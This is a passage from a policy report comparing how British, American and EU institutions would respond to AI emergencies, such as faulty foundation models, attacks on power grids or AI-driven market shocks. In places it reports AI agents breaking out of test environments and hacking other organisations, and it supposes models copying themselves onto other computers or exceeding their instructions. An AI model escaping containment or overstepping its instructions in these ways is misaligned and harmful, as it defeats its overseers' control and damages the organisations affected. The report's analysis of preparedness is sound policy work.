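| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety, Government Digital Service | Keep networks and government websites running, deal with false information |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, innovation, scrutiny of investments for security risks | Advise on technology firms and find outside researchers |

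A new AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs, drives the overall strategy and reports directly to the Prime Minister.

The obvious objection to the change is that it splits responsibility between ministers. One secretary of state used to be responsible for most of these subjects and could settle a disagreement between the telecoms and AI teams within a single department. Now, if an AI agent sent false emergency messages over the phone network, the people who understood the agent and those who dealt with the phone companies would work for different ministers. Any reorganisation also disrupts contact lists and habits of working together, and this one came in a year when AI incidents were becoming more common.

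The government argues that technology is not a separate sector. It regards innovation as the basis of all future industry, culture and public services, so it prefers to put each function where it can have the most direct effect. This argument is mainly about economic growth and doesn't address emergencies. But the change has one clear advantage in a crisis, because AISI's testers now belong to the same department as COBR. The officials who convene ministers should therefore find it easier to get an expert opinion on a failing model.

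The move also gives the Cabinet Office the best claim to lead on AI, if the lead normally goes to the department that makes policy on the subject. It would then not have to find another department to lead. But the system would lose the neutral party it relies on when departments disagree, and nobody would be an obvious replacement if the lead failed. The Cabinet Office also has a stake in the outcome, because it is in charge of spreading AI through the civil service. In an emergency, its officials might have to recommend switching off a system that their colleagues had persuaded other departments to install.

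### Plans for harmful AI agents

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said officials would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. He also promised a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The work involves the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI.

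The Cabinet Office gave the reason for a separate plan in a press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It warned that an incident with AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. If so, a plan that begins with a lead department collecting reports from other ministries may be too slow, and the government would want to decide in advance who can cut off an agent's access.

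Narayan called the work a first step and named no lead. His list of participants suits a response to an AI agent that breaks into computer systems. The list omits the Treasury, the health ministry and the Ministry of Defence, although those departments would have to deal with much of the damage. The plan, as he described it, also does not cover a faulty model that gives bad answers without acting on its own, or a market crash caused by trading systems.

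AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but its knowledge of the newest models depends on goodwill. Narayan reported that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the AI companies and the United States to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The government could have to negotiate for access again during an emergency, though ministers are considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should do more about loss of control.

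On 30 November, the Prime Minister announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible. The committee is meant to make the most of AI while managing it safely, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Because the Prime Minister chairs it, the committee can settle disputes between departments, which neither AISI nor the AI minister can do.

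The announcement gives the committee no stated role in an emergency. Under the *Amber Book*, ministers would meet in COBR during the first phase, and the Prime Minister would choose other committees if the emergency continued. The AI committee could well become one of those. Until someone writes that down, a minister with urgent news about a model could plausibly take it to COBR, the AI committee, the AI Taskforce or the National Security Council's resilience committee. McGuinness had warned the Lords in July that extra committees tend to look good on a chart while the real work happens elsewhere.

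More detail may come with the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government intends to publish on 9 December 2026. Narayan has said it will set out the approach to cyber security for the age of AI and call on every business and organisation to share the responsibility. The plan may therefore be more useful to companies trying to keep intruders out than to officials who need to know which minister to contact.

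## Written plans: United States federal agencies

The United States relies mainly on two separate systems, one for disasters and one for cyber incidents, and has no single equivalent of Britain's list of lead departments. An AI emergency could trigger one or both systems, but a serious fault with no attacker might not fit well into either.

### The disaster system

The National Response Framework is the federal government's general guide to disaster response. The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the federal response, mostly through FEMA, while other agencies take charge of particular kinds of help. The framework's 2019 edition divides this help into 15 "emergency support functions". For instance, the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates medical help, and the Energy Department coordinates the restoration of power. Normally, a state governor asks for help, and the president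 then decides whether to declare an emergency or a major disaster. Either declaration releases federal money.

These arrangements deal mainly with an emergency's consequences. If a faulty model sent patients to the wrong clinics in several states, FEMA could arrange medical teams and supplies. But none of the 15 functions is for software or AI, so nobody would clearly have the job of finding the fault or dealing with the model's developer. The president could still designate a lead agency, but someone would first have to advise the president on which one to choose.

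The great advantage of a general-purpose system in facing an unfamiliar hazard is that the staff and phone lists are the same whatever has gone wrong. That advantage may be shrinking. In a March 2025 executive order, President Trump told officials to review national preparedness policy and move away from an "all-hazards" approach. FEMA also lost about 2,000 employees in the first half of that year.

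### Three leads for a cyber incident

The federal response to cyber incidents follows Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which splits the lead by type of work. The FBI leads the "threat response", which means gathering evidence, working out who is responsible and trying to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems, finding others with the same weakness and judging whether the damage could spread. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. A federal agency that is a victim manages the effects on its own work.

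These leads apply to "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few other listed interests. The agencies then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, and any two agencies that regularly attend the White House's Cyber Response Group can request one. The request option is a good safeguard against a stalled response, because two agencies can act without waiting for the White House. A group must also form if the incident affects companies that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as so critical that a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects.

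The sector leads, the federal agencies responsible for each kind of critical infrastructure, join when an incident affects their industries. They include the Treasury for finance, the health department for hospitals and the Energy Department for the electricity grid. An AI failure that hit all three would bring together at least six agencies, even before the developer was invited. Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to stop working well at about that size. The White House directive also allows companies, states and foreign governments to take part.

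The group is closer to shared governance than to a lead organisation. Each agency keeps its own legal powers and, normally, control of its own staff, and none of the three leads outranks the others. Suppose the FBI wants a hospital to leave a server untouched as evidence, while the asset-response team wants to restore it so that surgeons can see their operating lists. Responders must balance the investigation against public safety and the return to normal operations, but the directive has no rule on who decides. An unresolved dispute would presumably go to the Cyber Response Group and then to the National Security Council.

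The agencies' work also overlaps. The FBI looks for additional victims while Homeland Security looks for others at risk, and both would call the same companies. The FBI now wants to warn victims sooner and disrupt hackers more often (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*). Quicker warnings should help, as long as the two agencies have agreed on what to tell people.

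### A 2016 arrangement with newer offices

Some of the offices involved have changed since the directive. The Homeland Security centre that it made responsible for asset response became part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. In 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director, who must coordinate planning for the response to major cyberattacks. Both the National Security Council's staff and the Director therefore have a claim to coordinate from the White House, and the directive doesn't settle which comes first because it predates the Director's post.

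The three-way split between the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies seems to have survived. Matthews described the same division in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, written after the computer outages of November 2026.

Matthews's source for it was a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which is where the details belong. The existing plan dates from 2016, and CISA has a statutory duty to update, maintain and exercise it. CISA published the draft in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. Matthews was still describing the draft 21 months later, so there is apparently no final version.

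The draft of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) has a six-level severity scale, from white for a trivial or unconfirmed incident to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. The scale ranks incidents by harm, so an accidental failure could in principle reach the top level. But the plan's response phase includes identifying the perpetrators and holding them accountable, which makes sense only for an attack. CISA expected to write further plans for more specific problems, and AI would be an obvious subject for one.

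Some companies have lost patience with how the government plans for a major cyber crisis. The main aim of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, is to change that planning (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

### When there is no attacker

The 2016 directive can cover accidents. Its introduction mentions malfunction and human error, and its definition of a cyber incident includes any event on a network that endangers the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. A faulty update that crashed hospital computers would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a model that kept running but gave bad answers would. Wrong entries in patients' records damage the integrity of information, but a fraud check that turns away a genuine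 customer may not endanger any of the three.

Even if officials agreed that a fault qualified, the directive's division of labour would suit it badly. The FBI is one of the three lead agencies because a significant incident will often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. That is reasonable while nobody knows the cause. But if the FBI rules out an attack, it loses most of its work, and the directive has no procedure for handing over.

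CISA would then have the best claim to deal with the model. It leads the asset response and is also the sector lead for information technology, where an AI developer fits best. But its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, so it could urge a private developer to withdraw a model, not use a directive to force the withdrawal.

Under the directive, federal responders generally let affected companies decide how to notify other companies and the public. This suits a bank that has suffered a break-in. But the developer of a faulty model might also count as an affected company. Responders could then leave it to warn its own customers, and it would have a commercial reason to delay.

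The two systems cover the four kinds of AI emergency unevenly. The entries below are inferences from their rules.

| AI emergency | Cyber system | Disaster system |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack an electricity network | Fits well, with the Energy Department joining the three leads | Helps people through a long blackout |
| A foundation model is faulty | May qualify, but the FBI has no offender to pursue | Helps if hospitals or other services fail |
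| An AI agent exceeds its instructions | Qualifies if the agent endangers computer systems | Has little to do unless people are in physical danger |
| AI trading causes a market shock | Probably does not qualify if the computers work normally | Fits poorly |

The American definition of a cyber incident includes imminent danger, so it could cover a model that had copied itself onto other computers but had not yet disrupted anything. On this point, the American rules are better than the published British list.

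### An early search for the gaps

Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in 2024, using a version of scenario analysis. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the federal government could detect, prevent, or respond to the danger, and asked what was missing. They sorted the gaps into three stages: detection, escalation to senior officials, and response.

The escalation stage is easy to overlook. In the team's loss-of-control scenario, the warning sign is that a model has become very good at AI research. A junior official might report this promptly to a superior who does not see the danger and does nothing. A better phone list would not fix this, so the team also recommended briefings and training for national security officials.

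Speed was also a concern, because in the same story the government has about 48 hours to stop work on the model, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. The team therefore called for clearer delegation, so that each agency knows what others do and do not expect of it. They suggested formal plans, written agreements between agencies, and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. A new AI emergency preparedness office could do some of this work.

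But the study did not itself propose who should do what. It assigned the urgent steps to "the federal government" as a whole and listed CISA, Homeland Security and the FBI as possible hosts for a hotline. It also used only written scenarios, which can show that a task is assigned to no one but not whether a capable official would do it anyway.

The government's means of detection have changed since then. When the team wrote, an order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration has since turned to voluntary access. It has also given some agencies new AI duties, mostly for work before an emergency.

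### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 contained a short section on incident response. It called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, to work with industry so that response teams' standards and equipment account for AI. CISA was to revise its playbooks, the step-by-step guides that federal agencies follow after a security breach, so that security officers would consult AI specialists, including those at CAISI. The plan also proposed a centre under Homeland Security for sharing information about threats to AI security.

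These were sensible additions to the existing cyber system, but they did not designate a lead agency for an AI emergency. New playbooks would be more useful to a federal department whose own AI system failed than to a private hospital.

The follow-up has been uneven. In June 2026 the president ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that overlaps with the proposed information-sharing centre, but he assigned it to the Treasury. A month later CISA disclosed that it had lacked a playbook for an incident of its own. *The US agency that defends federal networks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a contractor had exposed government credentials on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, and that CISA's staff had to write the playbook while dealing with the leak.

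### Who does what under the June 2026 order

The clearinghouse is part of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also provides for voluntary early government access to models. A developer can ask the government whether a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". If they are, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order's main duties are as follows.

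| Body | Duties under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Set up the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair; help design the access scheme |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models are covered; help design the access scheme |
| CISA | Issue directives on defending civilian federal systems; help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools; help design the access scheme |
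| National Cyber Director | Advise on all of this work |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advise on the access scheme |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order divides up the work of preparation but names no lead for an emergency. The scheme could still help in one, because officials who had spent a month with a model would know more about it if it later escaped or criminals misused it, and they would know whom to call at the company.

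The help would be narrower for other emergencies, because the threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model with modest hacking skills could run insurance claims and hospital bookings across the country without meeting it. The prosecutors' part is similarly limited because it concerns people who use AI to commit crimes. It offers little when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

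The order does not mention CAISI, which some experts want as the lead body in an AI emergency. Commerce advises on the access scheme through NIST's director, but the head of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are covered. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the two notable changes from a rejected May draft are both in the part on model access, so the late bargaining seems to have been about what happens before a model's release.

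An agency's role in the order is also a poor guide to its legal power. The order gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role, but ten days after the president signed it, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the market.

### A new task force and a smaller CISA

In October 2026, President Trump announced another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

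In an emergency, the task force might already be able to reach the companies' chief executives directly. That would give it a practical claim to lead, whatever its formal role, even though engaging with companies is different from running a response. It would then be a third possible coordinator near the president, alongside the National Security Council and the National Cyber Director.

CISA was missing from the announcement and from later public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought its absence could make it harder for the group to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA's absence matters more in an accident than in an attack. The FBI and the intelligence agencies can supply much of what the White House needs to know about a foreign hacker, but CISA is the agency whose main job is to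 help the organisations that have stopped working.

CISA would have to do that job with fewer people, since it had lost a third of its staff by July 2026, as Constantin reported. The cyber directive lets agencies bring in extra resources when an incident exceeds their normal capacity, but several agencies would probably need the same AI engineers at once.

In November, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If staff use the guidance well, it should help with the escalation problem that Wasil and colleagues described, at least for warnings that reach CISA first.

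A subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026, titled *Not If, But When*, on advanced AI, encryption and the country's preparation for a major incident. The four listed witnesses come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. Members can ask them which agency would take charge, but none is from CISA, FEMA or the White House, and none would make that decision.

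## Written plans: the European Union's crisis arrangements

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union (EU) has no head of government who can settle a dispute over who leads. Under its treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU can only support national civil protection. When an AI failure crosses a border, each government therefore chooses its own lead, and the EU tries to get those leads to share information and agree on what to do. It has several arrangements for this and, since August 2026, a regulator with legal powers over the companies that make AI models.

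### Bringing governments together

The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) is the EU's arrangement for coordinating governments in a major crisis. It belongs to the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet. The government that holds the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, decides whether to activate the IPCR. A member state can also trigger it by invoking the solidarity clause in the EU's treaties.

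The arrangement has three levels. In monitoring mode, which the Council of the European Union does not count as a true activation, governments and EU bodies share existing reports. In information-sharing mode, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the EU's diplomatic service also write analytical reports. Full activation adds crisis meetings, chaired by the presidency, where participants prepare proposals for ministers or national leaders. Participants can also identify a gap in the response and invite an EU body to fill it. That could help with a jurisdiction gap, provided some body has the powers to accept.

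Past activations took days. According to the Council of the European Union's guide, *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, France moved to full activation three days after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Spain did so 12 days after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The activation most closely related to AI was in April 2024, when Belgium chose information-sharing mode to deal with foreign interference in the coming European elections, just after EU leaders had warned of disinformation, including through AI. Officials knew the election date in advance, but they would have no such notice of a faulty model.

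The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) is the round-the-clock contact point for the IPCR. Its main work is civil protection. When a country cannot cope with a disaster and asks for help, the centre coordinates what other countries offer. Like FEMA, it deals with the consequences of a disaster. If an AI failure left a region without power, the centre could arrange generators, but it would not command the national teams that brought them. Another body would have to find the fault in the model.

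### The cyber networks

The *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), a non-binding recommendation from the Council of the European Union, is the EU's plan for a serious cyber incident. It divides the work into three levels. At the technical level, national computer security teams compare evidence through the CSIRTs network. At the operational level, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe) connects national cyber crisis authorities, assesses the damage, proposes ways to limit it and briefs the political level, which is the Council. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat for both networks.

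Member states keep the primary responsibility throughout. EU law requires each of them to have at least one cyber crisis authority and, if it has several, to name one as coordinator. This requirement is firmer than the American directive, which gives three agencies equal standing. No one has the equivalent coordinating role at the European level. Each network decides for itself whether to activate, and the Commission is a full member of EU-CyCLONe in some incidents and only an observer in others. EU-CyCLONe, with 27 national authorities, is also several times larger than the networks in which Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to work well.

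The blueprint applies to a "large-scale" incident, one that is too much for a single member state to handle or has a significant impact on at least two. An incident can be any event, not only an attack, that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that people reach through computer systems. Because the definition covers services, a case in which a bank's fraud checks turn away genuine customers would fit it more easily than it would fit the American definition.

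The blueprint gave EU-CyCLONe a year to diagram who informs whom and who decides, and two years to agree on a common severity scale. Until that scale exists, which may not be before June 2027, two countries could rate the same failure quite differently.

An annex matches each critical sector with European crisis mechanisms. Health has about a dozen, mostly for disease, dangerous chemicals or shortages. Digital infrastructure, IT service management and digital providers have none, and a model's developer would probably fall under one of those three. Like Britain's list of lead departments, the annex covers the sectors that a faulty model would harm better than it covers the company that made the model. The annex also omits the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, although the office could presumably take part as one of the Commission's services.

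### A separate framework for finance

Banks and markets have their own arrangement, the systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). The EU's banking, insurance and securities supervisors announced it in July 2024, in the European Banking Authority's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024). A year later, the blueprint still described it as under development. It was operational by June 2026, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning from the body that monitors threats to the whole financial system.

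The board had recommended the framework in 2021 because it feared that financial authorities would have to work with bodies they rarely dealt with, such as ENISA. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) notes that the scale of a technical disruption may influence which financial tools the authorities choose, while concern for financial stability may influence how cyber experts contain the problem. For example, shutting down a payment system might be the safest way to stop an intruder but might also quickly cause a panic.

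Cross-border failures are common in finance, and most do not start with an attack. Of the 3,383 major computer incidents in the supervisors' first annual review, about a third spread across borders and only a tenth were cyber incidents (Sikder, 2026, *EU's First DORA Review*).

### One faulty model in three countries

Suppose a bad update to a foundation model makes Irish banks reject genuine customers, sends Spanish patients to the wrong clinics and scrambles the timetable for Polish freight trains, but nobody yet knows the update is the cause.

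Each government would start with its own lead, and the three leads would probably be a finance ministry, a health ministry and a transport ministry that don't routinely contact one another. The companies would report the incidents to their regulators on different deadlines. Someone in the CSIRTs network would be most likely to connect the three failures, because national technical teams compare evidence there. But the blueprint only encourages them to share what they know about a significant incident, and a railway company might treat the problem as an ordinary scheduling fault and tell no one.

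The table shows what could follow. The last column is an inference from the rules.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What it could do here |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRTs network | The network itself | Trace the three failures to one model |
| EU-CyCLONe | The network itself | Assess the total damage and propose a common response |
| EU-SCICF | Financial authorities | Judge whether the banks' trouble threatens the financial system |
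| Civil protection, through the ERCC | A country that asks for help | Send staff or supplies to Spanish hospitals |
| IPCR | The Council presidency | Bring the governments and EU bodies together |
| AI Act enforcement | The Commission | Demand information from the developer and examine the model |

Two of these arrangements could easily cover the Irish banks at the same time. EU-CyCLONe would assess the banks as part of the wider incident, and EU-SCICF would assess them as a risk to financial stability. The blueprint warns against creating sector bodies that duplicate EU-CyCLONe's tasks, and the European Systemic Risk Board maintains that its framework covers only what others do not. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but an Irish official might still have to join two calls about the same banks and could get different advice on each, for example to disconnect the model at once or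 to keep payments moving until Monday.

The developer could face a similar problem. National security teams would want its logs to restore services, and the AI Office would want many of the same logs to judge whether the company had broken the law. A company that may be fined has reason to let its lawyers read every answer first, which would slow the engineers who only want to know what changed in the update.

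The rules are clearer about the political level. Before full activation of the IPCR, the Commission is supposed to gather information from different sectors and propose a joint plan. Afterwards, the Council coordinates the political response and the other arrangements contribute to its work. The Commission would know far more about the incident by then, so the success of the handover would depend on how well it briefed the Council presidency.

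This coordination would not restore the earlier version of the model. If the developer refused to restore it, the three governments would need someone with legal power over the company.

### Could the AI Office lead?

The European Commission is the obvious candidate to lead, because it has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through the AI Office. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what the Commission can do when a developer of one of the most capable models breaks the rules on systemic risk. It can request information and access to the model, require the developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

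Some of these powers would be very useful in an emergency. Under a requirement to reduce risks, a company might have to go back to last week's version of its model. A Commission decision would also apply across the single market, so Ireland, Spain and Poland would not each have to negotiate with the same company.

But these are supervisory powers that apply when a provider fails to comply with its duties, and a developer can follow every rule and still release a bad update. The Act's definition of systemic risk may be another obstacle. It covers harm to public health and safety that spreads at scale, but only if the risk is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. A developer could argue that its booking error had nothing to do with those capabilities. Loss of control fits the definition better, since the Commission named it as a covered risk when enforcement began, according to 1848's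 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The procedure is also designed for investigations. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* outlines rules, in force since 10 August, on choosing independent experts, companies' written comments on preliminary findings and access to the case file. These safeguards are appropriate before a large fine but would be out of place in the first hours of an emergency. The Commission could, however, ask for information without first going through the steps for a fine.

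A panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert can lead to requests for documents, an evaluation and demands for action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, more than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

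The office also has a small staff for a crisis role. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Most of the leading external organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and the Commission does not expect to have a European evaluation capacity until 2027.

These limits suggest that the AI Office should support a crisis response rather than lead it. It could get answers from the developer and apply legal pressure if necessary. But it has no links to Spanish hospitals, so national leads would have to tell it, probably through the IPCR, how withdrawing the model would affect patients. No published European plan sets out how they should do this.

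The Commission has given more thought to a different emergency, in which Europe suddenly loses access to a model. By the end of 2026 it plans to publish guidance on access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including what to do if a company or foreign government cuts it off. This is a real possibility, since the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models only a month before the plan came out. In such a case, Europe would have to manage the effects of an order from Washington.

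### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of its powers concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

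On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world, while the Commission can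 point out that the agents entered the systems of real organisations.

Whether the exemption applies matters in emergencies because a test is a likely setting for an agent's escape. If it does apply, the AI Office might have to rely on a company's goodwill to get the logs when it needs them most. The inquiries also give some indication of how quickly the Commission can establish the facts. In October, about three months after the first disclosure, it was still asking whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU. This is a partly unfair measure, since the Commission's powers began only in August and the immediate danger had passed, but a body leading a live response would need that answer on the first day.

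### Preparing agreements before a crisis

The European Union's arrangements apply only within its borders, while many AI developers and servers are elsewhere. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue for preparing wider international arrangements before a crisis. Their paper for the London think tank Chatham House starts from the view that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible at present. A crisis could make governments willing to cooperate, but only for a short time, so the preparation has to come first. They point out that Chernobyl led to international norms on nuclear safety and that the 2008 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board. They conclude that such responses went best when officials could build on existing institutions and expertise.

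They mainly propose that governments draft agreements in advance and keep them ready. Governments would settle the scope and main duties, divide the text into parts they could match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. They model this on a 2016 deal to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which governments concluded fairly quickly because the United States had led the drafting of a text years before.

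Chatham House also recommends emergency lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and cross-border technical response teams. National governments would adopt contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Such powers could keep a response from stalling, but someone would still have to decide whether the conditions had been met.

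Most of this advice covers the rules that would follow a crisis, not who would take charge during one. The emergency lines and response teams are the exceptions, and they would help most in the three-country example, where officials might need to reach a developer's home government overnight. The historical argument also has a weakness, because crises that produced new institutions are easier to find than crises that governments forgot. The paper does include Covid-19 as a warning, since the international response was disjointed even though health bodies already existed.

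The obstacles are serious. According to the paper, the United States sees no reason to restrict its own AI industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights. International organisations have little power to enforce rules, and private companies hold most of the information about how models fail. Drafting early avoids some of these obstacles by postponing the arguments about enforcement, cost and sovereignty, but those are the hardest questions, and governments would then face them during an emergency.

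Chatham House therefore suggests starting with allies that already trust one another, such as the members of the EU or the G7, and basing the response teams in the international network of AI safety institutes. This looks achievable, but it would help much less if the faulty model came from a Chinese company, because the allied teams might be unable to reach its engineers or see its logs.

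## Sector rules: one failed model and many regulators

Sector regulators, which each supervise one industry, would probably be the first public bodies to hear about a faulty AI model. A bank would call its financial supervisor, and a hospital its health authority. Neither regulator normally has power over the company that made the model, and each would know only about the damage in its own industry.

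### Power over users and power over suppliers

A regulator usually has power over a company because the company needs its permission for an activity, such as taking deposits or running a power line. A banking supervisor can therefore make a bank stop using a fraud-detection product, but it usually can't give orders to the software company that sold the product, let alone to the developer of the foundation model inside it. The bank is responsible for its suppliers and has to control them through contracts.

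This works well enough when one bank has a bad supplier and can switch to another, but not when most banks depend on the same model. If the supervisor told them all to disconnect it, they would lose their fraud checks at the same time, and the developer would still be under no order to repair it.

Governments oversee suppliers more directly in finance than in other sectors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Any outside company that sells computing services to a bank or insurer is a third-party provider, but only "critical" ones come under EU-level oversight, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* To choose them, the EU's three financial supervisors collected the registers in which financial companies list their computing contracts. They then judged how important each provider was and how easily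 its customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes, but not order them to make those changes. If a provider ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend the service, which again puts the burden on the users.

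Britain's critical third parties regime has stronger powers but covers fewer companies. The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' advice. Three regulators can then make rules for these companies, enforce those rules and collect information, as HM Treasury (2024) explained. They are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The law also lets them give the companies directions. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026.

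Both regimes cover cloud companies, but neither first list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also build models, and a bank that rents a model through a designated cloud service may get some protection, but a bank that buys access directly from an undesignated developer gets none from this regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), Linklaters expected further designations over time.

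Two gaps would remain even if the Treasury did as the committee asked. First, according to FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the British regulators oversee only the resilience of services to financial firms, so their oversight doesn't extend to a hospital using the same service. The second gap is in the oversight of suppliers' own suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) points out that some companies outside the EU list arguably qualify for it, and that a global outage on the day the list was published showed how much depends on firms further down the chain. A model developer will often be one of those firms, because banks tend to buy finished products rather than the model itself.

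### One update, three industries

Suppose a developer updates a widely used model, and the new version starts giving plausible but wrong answers. In one EU country, a bank's fraud checks reject genuine customers, a hospital's triage tool ranks some urgent patients too low, and a grid operator's planning tool underestimates electricity demand on a cold evening. Three software companies sell these products, and none of the users knows about the update.

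The bank's call centre notices the problem by eleven. If managers class it as a major incident at four in the afternoon, they must send the financial supervisor a first report by eight. The hospital's nurses spend the afternoon overruling the triage tool. At five the hospital recognises a significant incident, so it must send the national cyber authorities an early warning by five on Tuesday afternoon. The grid operator's planners buy extra power on Monday night, blame the weather forecast and report nothing.

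The developer starts getting complaints on Tuesday. If it suspects its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, it may have until Thursday to tell the AI Office. By then the financial supervisor has had the bank's report for almost three days and has probably treated it as a banking problem.

The table lists the main deadlines for organisations like these. NIS2 is the EU's cyber security directive for essential services, and CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act.

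| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
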